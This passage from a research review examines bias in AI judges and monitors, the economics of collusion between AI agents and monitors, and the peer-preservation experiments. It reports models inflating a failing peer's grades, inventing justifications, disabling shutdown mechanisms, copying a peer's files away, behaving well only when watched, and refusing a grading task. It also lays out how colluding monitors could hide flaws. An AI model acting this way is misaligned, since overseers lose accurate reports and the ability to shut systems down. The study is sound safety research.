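Both explanations assume that judges are biased toward their own work. Early studies could not establish this, because a judge that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Later studies have tried to control for answer quality, either by showing the same answer to several judges or by showing one judge equally bad answers from several authors.

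### One answer, several judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, put 620 real questions from American physicians to eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models did this, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

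Counting wins alone can mislead. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, but the other models also ranked Opus first, and it overrated itself by slightly less than one place. Marks out of five can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, which may just mean that it marks all answers strictly.

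Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 questions, this time showing the judges the name of each answer's author. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This counts against self-recognition as the cause of the bias, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers without the names.

Showing every judge the same answer rules out differences in answer quality, but the judges may still disagree about which treatment is right. A model that favors a certain drug when answering will also favor it when judging, so it would rank its own answer higher than other judges do even without a bias toward its own work. The physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the judges were wrong to prefer their own.

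### One judge, equally bad answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, but earlier studies had treated any vote for the judge's own answer in such cases as self-preference. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and had the judge vote again, so that only the difference between the two votes could be attributed to favouritism.

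The table gives the average probability that a judge voted for the worse answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

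Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. None of the apparent self-preference remained on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both less likely to vote for the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

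Larger models tend to show more of the remaining tenth, as the table suggests. Most of the judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may show more of it. The control may also remove too much. If some of the replacement answers came from the judge's own model family, the subtraction would also cancel out any preference for that family.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a similar result using material that contained no writing by the models. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good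 each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average advantage judges gave their own selections was 0.003 points.

These controls change the explanation for a judge's errors but don't remove the errors. A judge that backs its own wrong answer half the time is a poor check on itself, whether the cause is bias toward its own work or a failure to recognize the mistake.

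### Checklists and code

Judges might have less room for favouritism if they had to answer yes or no to specific criteria instead of giving an overall mark. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 judges and criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a certain test. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own work on a criterion with how often it wrongly passed work by unrelated models.

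On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as to pass those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for Qwen 3 235B. On simple instructions such as the one about commas, the bias was statistically clear for only two judges.

The factor of 20 is less alarming given that GPT-5 got 97 per cent of its verdicts on code right. The factor would be 20 whether a judge wrongly passed 20 per cent of its own failures and 1 per cent of other models', or 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

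GPT-5 may also fail mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the work by how often the 12 judges had assessed it correctly. The ratio was still about 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder groups, and zero in the easiest. However, this grouping reflects what judges in general find hard. If GPT-5 misreads a problem that other models understand, it may write faulty code and then judge the code by the same misreading. The result is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 judges its own code badly, but weaker evidence that it favours the code because it wrote it. Substituting another model's faulty programs, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would help to show whether authorship is the cause.

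Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on more subjective criteria. No program can check these criteria, so they compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, which could easily change the order of two closely matched models. The small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong bias of this kind.

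*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that models favour their own ideas when predicting results. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented 288 changes to machine-learning programs. These three models and two others then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real results. Models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to +0.08.

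This is good evidence against a universal bias, because the predictors were current models and real experiments supplied the ground truth. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to be changes that would make the score worse. A model has little reason to overrate those, so including them could have made any favouritism towards the rest harder to detect.

### Family preference

In the study of medical answers, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. One of those answers was always the judge's own, so this figure mixes family preference with self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated the two preferences by never letting a judge rate its own answers. Judges from four families of freely downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families, in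 both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total.

Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour their own model family by comparing the support that one family's answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi's got 49.7 per cent from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points when the judge came from the same family, and the average gain over the four families was 6.7 points. A simpler method is to compare the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others, which showed a bias of 16 percentage points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge. Answer quality distorted both of those figures, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

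Human ratings of some of the answers did not explain the judges' preference for their own family's answers, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Those answers were also more predictable to the judges, which gave each word or word fragment in them about twice the probability, on average, that they gave those in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, their estimate of family preference fell by 61 per cent. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, but it fits Wataoka and colleagues' suggestion, which does not require a judge to recognise which model wrote an answer.

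The order of the answers affected the judges' choices more than family preference did. In 55.4 per cent of comparisons, the judges picked a different winner when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues counted these comparisons as ties, which cancels out the effect of order but may also hide some family preference.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that is related to it only through distillation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a student model is trained on text written by a teacher model, then judged by the teacher or a relative of the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's wording and formatting, and the judge may then reward these habits as if they were quality. The paper counts a judge as related to the teacher if they are the same model, if one was built from the other or trained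 on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge contests between the trained copies.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. For example, if a student wins 60 per cent of contests when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 per cent. Its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, or 20 per cent of that average. The score for a pair is the mean of the two students' figures. It reached 37.1 per cent on one set of questions with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers. For two evenly matched students,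 this would mean each won about 69 per cent of contests under its own teacher and 31 per cent under the other.

The score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. The score measures only how much the two judges disagree, so this doesn't prove that they were fair. If both judges reward the same habits, each will favour both students and the score will be zero.

Leakage increased with the proportion of the teacher's text in the training data and was worst in the smallest student models. Companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on, so an outsider who picks a judge from another developer can't be sure the judge is unrelated to the model it evaluates.

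### When a model reviews its own earlier step

In the studies so far, the judge evaluated answers written outside its current conversation. But a coding agent often writes a change and then checks it within the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models to see whether this affects their ratings. In the baseline, a model rated an action presented in a user's message in a new conversation. In a second format, the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced and rated the action in a single reply.

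One experiment used patches for real software problems, which the researchers could check by running the software's own tests. They measured how well a monitor's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that rates patches at random scores about 0.5.

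When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it put about 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a faulty patch in the wrong order. AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100 pairs) when the patch was its previous reply, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it wrote and rated the patch in one go. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed the order of the patches, so AUROC would have stayed the same.

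The researchers also planted comments in code that encouraged models to write insecure patches, then had the models decide whether to approve the results. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the patch was attributed to the model reviewing it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

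Merely telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whoever the prompt named as the author. Khullar and colleagues have not established why, but they suggest that producing an action works like a commitment and distorts later judgement, much as people tend to defend their own past choices. A statement about authorship would create no such commitment, because the patch still arrives in a user's message as something to inspect. When the patch is the model's own last reply, a harsh rating would contradict what the model has just done, and developers train models to behave consistently.

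Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that labels alone changed ratings. Judges rated the same selection of story ingredients 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model, regardless of who had made it. With research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings. Relative to the scales, though, the first shift is only slightly larger than the half-point that Khullar and colleagues considered small, and the second is smaller. Stated authorship probably has a slight effect, and actually having taken the step has a much larger one.

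Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Much of the bias disappears in such a test, even if the examples are presented as the monitor's own earlier replies, because the monitor did not produce them. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-review formats, AUROC was 0.99. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues also tried many other pairings and found that ratings rose most when a model reviewed its own patches. A developer who relied on the fixed examples would expect the monitor to order one pair in a hundred wrongly, but in use it might order ten wrongly. The developer might also set the approval threshold too low, because faulty patches would receive higher ratings in use than in the test.

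The bias does not always disappear with fixed examples, since it also appeared in computer-use scenarios that the monitoring models had not generated. All of these tests were short and simple, so the size of the effect in an agent that works for hours is unknown.

### Where the bias matters

Self-attribution bias is the best established of these effects because the comparison holds the model and the action constant. It matters most when an agent decides mid-task whether its own next step is safe. It should matter much less in offline monitoring like that described by Anthropic in April, where a separate model reads the transcript afterwards.

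Family preference could still affect such a monitor if it comes from the same model family as the agent. A 6.7-point bias will rarely make a terrible answer win, but it can decide a close comparison, so it is most worrying when companies rank similar models or choose which answers to train on. Preference leakage poses the same danger in those settings and is harder to spot. Neither effect has been measured in monitors that look for sabotage, which must decide whether an action is dangerous rather than which of two answers reads better.

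The evidence for true self-preference is weaker. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes most of the effect that early studies measured, though larger models still show some of it on certain tasks. The large biases that Ansari, Pombal and their colleagues found in newer models have not yet been tested with that control. Until they are, a company can't tell whether a model that approves its own faulty code is favoring its own work or misinterpreting the problem again.

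## What would collusion between AI systems require?

A colluding monitor, unlike one with a blind spot, needs a reason to stay silent. Economists worked out decades ago when a human inspector would accept a bargain to stay silent. Their theory is a useful starting point because it specifies what each party to the bargain must have.

### The price of silence

The standard model of collusion comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an economics paper about coalitions inside organisations. A principal owns a business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. Sometimes the supervisor finds evidence the agent wants hidden, such as evidence that the job was much easier than the principal thinks. She can hide it and claim she found nothing, but she can't forge evidence. The agent can pay her to stay silent.

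The agent will pay at most what he gains from her silence, and part of the payment may disappear before it reaches her. A secret gift may be worth less to her than it cost him, and neither can go to court if the other cheats. She therefore reports honestly if:

reward for reporting > agent's gain from silence × (1 − share of the payment lost)

Suppose the agent gains 100 if the supervisor stays silent, and 40 per cent of any payment to her is lost on the way, so she can receive at most 60. If the principal offers her 50 for the evidence, the agent can pay 90, of which 54 reaches her. She is then 4 better off than if she had reported him, and he keeps 10. Any reward above 60 prevents the bargain, because the agent would have to pay more than 100 to match it. To match a reward of 65, for example, he would have to pay about 108.

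A second inspector lowers the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest. Suppose he has a one-in-four chance of uncovering the evidence, in which case the agent gains nothing and the supervisor pays a fine of 80. Her silence is then worth 75 to the agent on average, so she can receive at most 45. She also expects to lose 20 in fines, so a reward above 25 is enough.

The supervisor also can't forge evidence. If she could, a reward of 65 would tempt her to accuse innocent agents. An AI monitor can flag anything, but if it has to cite a specific line of the transcript, a reviewer can check that the line exists. The reviewer may still not know whether the line describes anything harmful, so this protection is weaker when the work is complicated.

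In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the share of a bribe that is lost in transfer from the supervisor's aversion to risk. They find that this share varies with the amount at stake and the accuracy of the supervision. A reward that keeps a supervisor honest when little is at stake may therefore fail when much more is.

An agent can also pay a supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when supervision costs little and is likely to find something. An AI monitor's deliberate inattention would be harder to prove than a false report, because its chain of thought would not mention a flaw the monitor had never looked for.

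### What could replace the payment?

Tirole's principal pays the reward with his own money, so he may prefer to tolerate some collusion. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that rewards for AI systems need not cost money and have no upper limit, because a developer can increase a number in training. The developer could apparently offer the monitor more than any agent could, but this works only if the reward motivates the monitor more than whatever it gets from silence, and a developer can't be sure what motivates a trained model.

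A monitor that shares the agent's goal doesn't need a payment to collude. If the agent's success is itself worth 80 to the monitor, a reward of 65 would no longer be enough, even if the agent couldn't pay it anything. Human auditors can have this motive too, like the examiner who wanted more of the pupils to reach university. Her sympathy happened to come from her own history, but a flaw in training could give the same unintended goal to every agent and monitor that runs on the same model.

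The two parties also need some confidence in each other. An agent that hides a flaw takes a risk if it doesn't know how the monitor will respond. A human employee has to sound out the supervisor, who may report the attempt. If the agent and the monitor are copies of one model, the agent can instead predict the monitor's response by considering what it would do in the monitor's place. This prediction won't be perfectly reliable, because the monitor has different instructions and sees different text, but it is better evidence than people usually have about each other. The same reasoning can also discourage collusion, since an honest model can expect its copy to be honest too.

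Models that are not copies of each other may still have learned from much of the same data, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. This shared history could lead them to expect the same behaviour from each other without discussing it, much as two friends who lose each other in a foreign city may both go to its most famous landmark. Human auditors who trained together or worked for the same firm have a weaker version of this.

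A channel for signals matters most when the two systems can't predict each other and have to reach an understanding. Human auditors usually have better channels than AI monitors because they can meet the people they audit and talk in private, whereas a developer can control what an AI monitor reads and who reads its replies. The only ones of these conditions that a human auditor completely lacks are an exact copy and a training history identical to the other party's.

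Some collusion requires neither messages nor payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace where each seller uses an AI agent to set prices and tells it to maximise profit. Each agent learns that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises, so they all keep prices high. Nobody would find an agreement by searching the sellers' messages, though the agents' reasoning might reveal what they were doing. The sellers have little reason to intervene because they profit too.

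Arrangements like this can collapse if one member cheats. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that stable collusion requires the members to detect cheating and credibly threaten to punish it. Soviet buyers and sellers could do both, because a buyer who reported a supplier might get less steel the next month. An AI monitor that reads one transcript and never meets the agent again can't return favours or take revenge. But systems that share a goal have no reason to cheat each other, so they wouldn't need the threat.

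### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers can deny AI systems most of the conditions for collusion. He is responding to a common belief that AI systems much more capable than people would inevitably collude against them, which would make it pointless to have one such system check another.

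According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know that the others are in the same position. Collusion is also easier when it can succeed without every system's cooperation. He therefore recommends using many systems that have different training and opposed tasks, exchange little information, make one-off decisions and know little about the wider situation. He also recommends that any one of them be able to expose the rest.

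He thinks that engineers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals produce better answers and varied critics catch more mistakes. In the organisation he describes, some systems compete to propose plans and others look for problems in them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

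Under Tirole's condition, having more critics makes collusion harder. If any of five critics can expose the agent, it has to bribe all five. At most 60 in bribes can reach them in total, so a reward of more than 12 for each critic prevents collusion, whereas a single supervisor would need more than 60. Even unreliable critics are useful if they decide independently. If ten critics each have a 20 per cent chance of speaking up, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. But if the ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 20 per cent, and if they share the agent's goal, they may all stay silent without a bribe. This is why Drexler needs the critics to be diverse as well as numerous.

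Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He argues that anyone who wants to dismiss the whole approach needs "something like a theorem". This is a fair point about logic, but a developer also needs to know whether companies can build the arrangements that work and would choose them.

### Yudkowsky's counter-argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with people.

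In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs some tiny machines, and another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. The checker can reason about the designer's code well enough to confirm that the commitment is genuine, so it approves. People can't reason about code this way, so they can't join the bargain or tell that it has happened.

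As in Tirole's model, the designer offers the checker a payment, but here the checker can verify the promise, which removes the losses that make human bribery inefficient. In the earlier example, the reward needed to keep the checker honest would rise from 60 to 100. If the designer offers half the universe, people probably have nothing comparable to offer.

A monitor may not need to be certain that the agent will cooperate before colluding with it. In a later exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky suggested that each system could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate and join them if the estimate was high enough. A very large promised reward can make up for weak trust. Suppose a monitor would get a reward of 60 for reporting the agent, but the agent promises it 1,000 for staying silent. Assume the monitor loses only the 60 if the agent breaks its promise. Silence then has the higher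 expected reward whenever the monitor thinks the agent is more than 6 per cent likely to keep its promise.

Opposed goals also don't guarantee that the systems will expose each other. Two rivals might each value control of the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they join forces and later fight over control with equal chances of winning, each expects 0.5. If one exposes the other and people shut both down, each gets 0, so both prefer to join forces. They would be indifferent only if each valued the other's victory at -1, as bad as its own victory is good. Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thinks developers are nowhere near able to build such a pair.

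The calculation changes if people reward the system that reports. If they keep it running and it values that at more than 0.5, it will do better by exposing its rival. The outcome then depends partly on whether the system believes people will keep their word, and whether they will still have the power to do so.

Yudkowsky also objects to training AI systems to watch one another, because this gives them practice reasoning about minds and deception. He would prefer a single system that works on a narrow technical problem and doesn't think about minds, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to. His objection applies to any effective monitor, because a monitor has to understand deception to recognise it.

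### How well do the assumptions hold?

Yudkowsky's strongest assumption is that the systems can verify each other's commitments. Researchers can't reliably read a large model's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up, and another AI system would have to work from the same numbers. But he is describing systems far more capable than today's, so this difficulty doesn't refute him, and copies of one model could avoid much of it anyway.

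He also concedes that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect the world from stronger ones that arrive soon afterwards. Drexler replies that the weaker systems could still excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and security testing, and that people could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems exist. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a period without collusion would last long enough to be useful, and less about whether today's monitors must collude.

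Several of Drexler's conditions have become harder to meet. He imagined a variety of specialised systems, but companies now run many copies of a few general models for very different jobs. He accepts that people should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. This doesn't mean that they share goals, but it suggests that using several vendors gives less diversity than it appears to. Agents increasingly work through long tasks in which each step depends on the last, so their decisions are often not one-off.

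Drexler also argued that language models fit poorly into a theory about agents, because their original training teaches them to predict text rather than pursue goals. A system without goals can't be bribed, but Bergemann and colleagues observe that the recent effort to make models economically useful has also made them behave more like optimizers. A monitor might still have no goals beyond its current task, but developers can no longer assume this just because it is a language model.

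Drexler would let the models that generate proposals and those that test them exchange messages people can't read, as long as the final plan is clear. This may produce better plans, but it gives the proposer and the tester a private channel, which is one of the conditions he says make collusion easier. The arrangement would then depend more on outside critics that don't use the channel.

Anthropic's April pipeline meets few of Drexler's conditions, since the agent and both monitors came from one model family. But people chose some transcripts to read without relying on a model's score, so they might have found a problem even if neither monitor had flagged it. The monitors also ran after the agent had finished, which limited any exchange between the agent and the monitors. Both features hinder collusion, but much less than the large and varied organisation Drexler describes would.

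### Can rewards make AI systems expose one another?

Drexler relies on systems having reasons to expose each other, and Bergemann and colleagues work out mathematically how a designer might supply those reasons. In an adapted version of one of their examples, two agents privately examine a plan that has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, both agents see a good sign. If it is unsafe, one sees a good sign and the other a bad one. Both agents want the plan to go ahead regardless, while people want to approve it only if it is safe.

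An agent that sees a good sign should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, while an agent that sees a bad sign knows that the other saw a good one. The designer asks each agent what it saw and scores its answer by how well the belief it would hold if that answer were true predicts the other agent's answer. A separate part of the reward cancels the agents' preference for going ahead. If one agent tells the truth, the other loses two-ninths of a point on average by lying, whichever sign it saw.

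In the general version of this method, a lie may also bring some outside benefit. The designer can outweigh that benefit by multiplying the scores, since there is no limit on the points they can award. If the benefit were worth at most 10 points and a lie lowered the score by two-ninths of a point, multiplying the scores by more than 45 would make lying a net loss. Bergemann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a related method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

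However, the proof covers only an agent that lies alone. If both agents in the example always report a good sign, the unsafe plan always goes ahead and each agent scores seven-ninths of a point every time, compared with an average of six-ninths when both are honest. Agents that couldn't rely on each other would have trouble keeping such a pact, because one that saw a bad sign could gain two-ninths of a point by breaking it. Two copies that could rely on each other to keep the pact would both do better by lying.

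Bergemann and colleagues also show how a designer could keep a biased monitor honest. A weak monitor learns how far a stronger system's aims differ from people's, then chooses that system's rewards from a fixed menu. If the monitor chooses honestly, the rewards exactly cancel the system's bias. If it misstates the bias, the rewards sometimes lead the system to take an extreme action that harms the monitor's aims more than lying could help them. The designer needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, not its direction.

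This threat works because the stronger system takes the extreme action whenever that serves its interests. If it had agreed with the monitor to refrain, the monitor could misstate the bias without triggering the extreme action. The menu therefore controls a monitor with its own agenda only while the two systems cannot make or keep such an agreement.

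## Have AI evaluators been seen to shield other AI systems?

These arguments assume that AI systems have goals that collusion could serve. Researchers can test part of that assumption by giving a model failing work to grade, letting it find out that a low grade will shut down the AI system that did the work, and seeing whether it still gives the low grade.

### Grading a failing colleague

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports experiments of this kind on eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google; GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional AI company, where it learned that it had interacted with another agent, its peer, before. Nobody told it to protect the peer.

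In one task, the model summarised a year of the peer's financial results and graded them from A to C under company guidelines. The results showed steady losses, so the guidelines required a C, which meant shutdown. In another, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, and the company would retire the peer if the score fell below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that deserved to fail. One version used factual questions, another used word associations, and a third used harmless text connected with the colour red as a stand-in for harmful output.

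The peer had one of three histories, each summarised by a trust score out of ten: 9.5 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed record and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Depending on the set-up, the model found this history in a company file, found it there and also read about it in its instructions, or retrieved it from a stored memory before starting work. The researchers subtracted a baseline when measuring grade inflation, which should remove some ordinary marking errors.

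All eight models protected their peers in some way. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less than peers they had reason to trust. Models inflated grades, interfered with shutdown mechanisms, moved a peer's files to safety, or behaved well only when they thought someone was watching.

The paper's headline figure, that rates reached "up to 99%", seems to describe disabling a shutdown mechanism rather than grading. It matches a result that Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports for Gemini 3 Flash, which disabled the mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. That is the highest rate among many combinations of model, behaviour and peer, so it is a poor guide to what a typical model does. It also does not measure how often a model asked only for a grade will inflate it.

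There is better evidence that some of the false grades were deliberate. The researchers gave the models a scratch pad for reasoning and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had noticed the errors, so a blind spot can't explain its false grades.

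Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Refusal also hinders oversight, but it is not collusion, because the company knows it has not received a grade.

### A replication, with people added

A separate team repeated the main experiments on five of the eight models, with about 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer. These models also graded in their peers' favour, and more so when the relationship was better. The team retested only the behaviours for which the original results were statistically significant.

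The sizes of the effects were less stable. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Two samples of 50 runs can differ by almost 20 points by chance when the true rate is near half, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger ones for Gemini probably have another cause. Potter's team also failed to reproduce its own published figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model behind the service in the meantime.

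The amount of reasoning also affected how often models protected their peers, at least in tests of whether they would save a peer's files. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. A single rate for each model therefore depends on settings that a user can change.

The replication added a test that kept the history and the grading task but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire after a low score. Across the four models tested, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the AI versus the person.

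This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to one another as a group, because such loyalty should have led them to protect the AI more. Potter's team had suggested two explanations, quoted in Fortune (2026): a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication supports the first but does not rule out the second, since a sample of this size could miss a modest difference, and models might protect people and AI systems for separate reasons.

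A grader that favours other AI systems out of ordinary sympathy is still biased. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which of its agents work well enough to keep. If the model is reluctant to cause a shutdown, its mistakes will mostly favour the worst agents, since those are the ones that accurate grades would shut down. The model then lacks incentive independence. A grader from another developer may have the same reluctance, so switching vendors might not help.

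### Did the scenarios produce the result?

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that the results reflect how the researchers built the experiment, and that the models may have recognised a simulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a trusted colleague, a failing score and an immediate shutdown make a familiar story, and a model trained on many stories may simply continue it. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said he would expect models trained on human data to protect others, as people tend to. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought the study treated the models too much like people, and that they are "just doing weird things".

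Potter replied that her team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation" and that the name describes an outcome. Her reply answers Wallich, but it doesn't show that the outcome would occur outside the experiment.

Dawn Song, who led the research, answered one version of the criticism by telling Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress how important it was to achieve a goal. Google DeepMind had found that models' efforts to avoid their own shutdown came largely from such language and almost disappeared without it. Song's team also ran some scenarios, though not the grading ones, in software that companies use for real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often protected its peer. But only the software was more realistic, and the model could still have recognised the story as a test.

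In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked four models to make shutdown decisions about themselves, with and without a peer in the scenario. Adding the peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1 to 43 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 per cent. Yang also tested decisions about a peer, and some models overrode the rules, some refused and some complied fully. These results support Potter's finding that the behaviour exists, but they also show that adding one element to a scenario can greatly change how often a model protects itself.

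Rates also seem to be lower in less dramatic settings. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a benchmark of realistic and benign scenarios in which resistance to shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent, well below the rates in engineered dilemmas. The benchmark did not test models grading their peers, so it only suggests that models would also protect each other less often in ordinary work. Models that recognise a test could bias the results in either direction, since they might act out the story or behave better than usual.

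### Leniency towards a stranger

A judge may also be lenient toward an AI system with which it has no history. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three judges labeled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the judge's instructions also stated that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

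The table gives the share of subtly harmful responses that each judge flagged as unsafe, for prompts from a safety test called HarmBench.

| Judge | No stakes mentioned | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The judges flagged fewer of these responses whenever the instructions mentioned stakes. The largest fall, 9.8 points, came with the promise of wider release, not the threat of shutdown. The effect was much smaller across all types of response. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points over two safety datasets, but their detailed results give falls of about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard.

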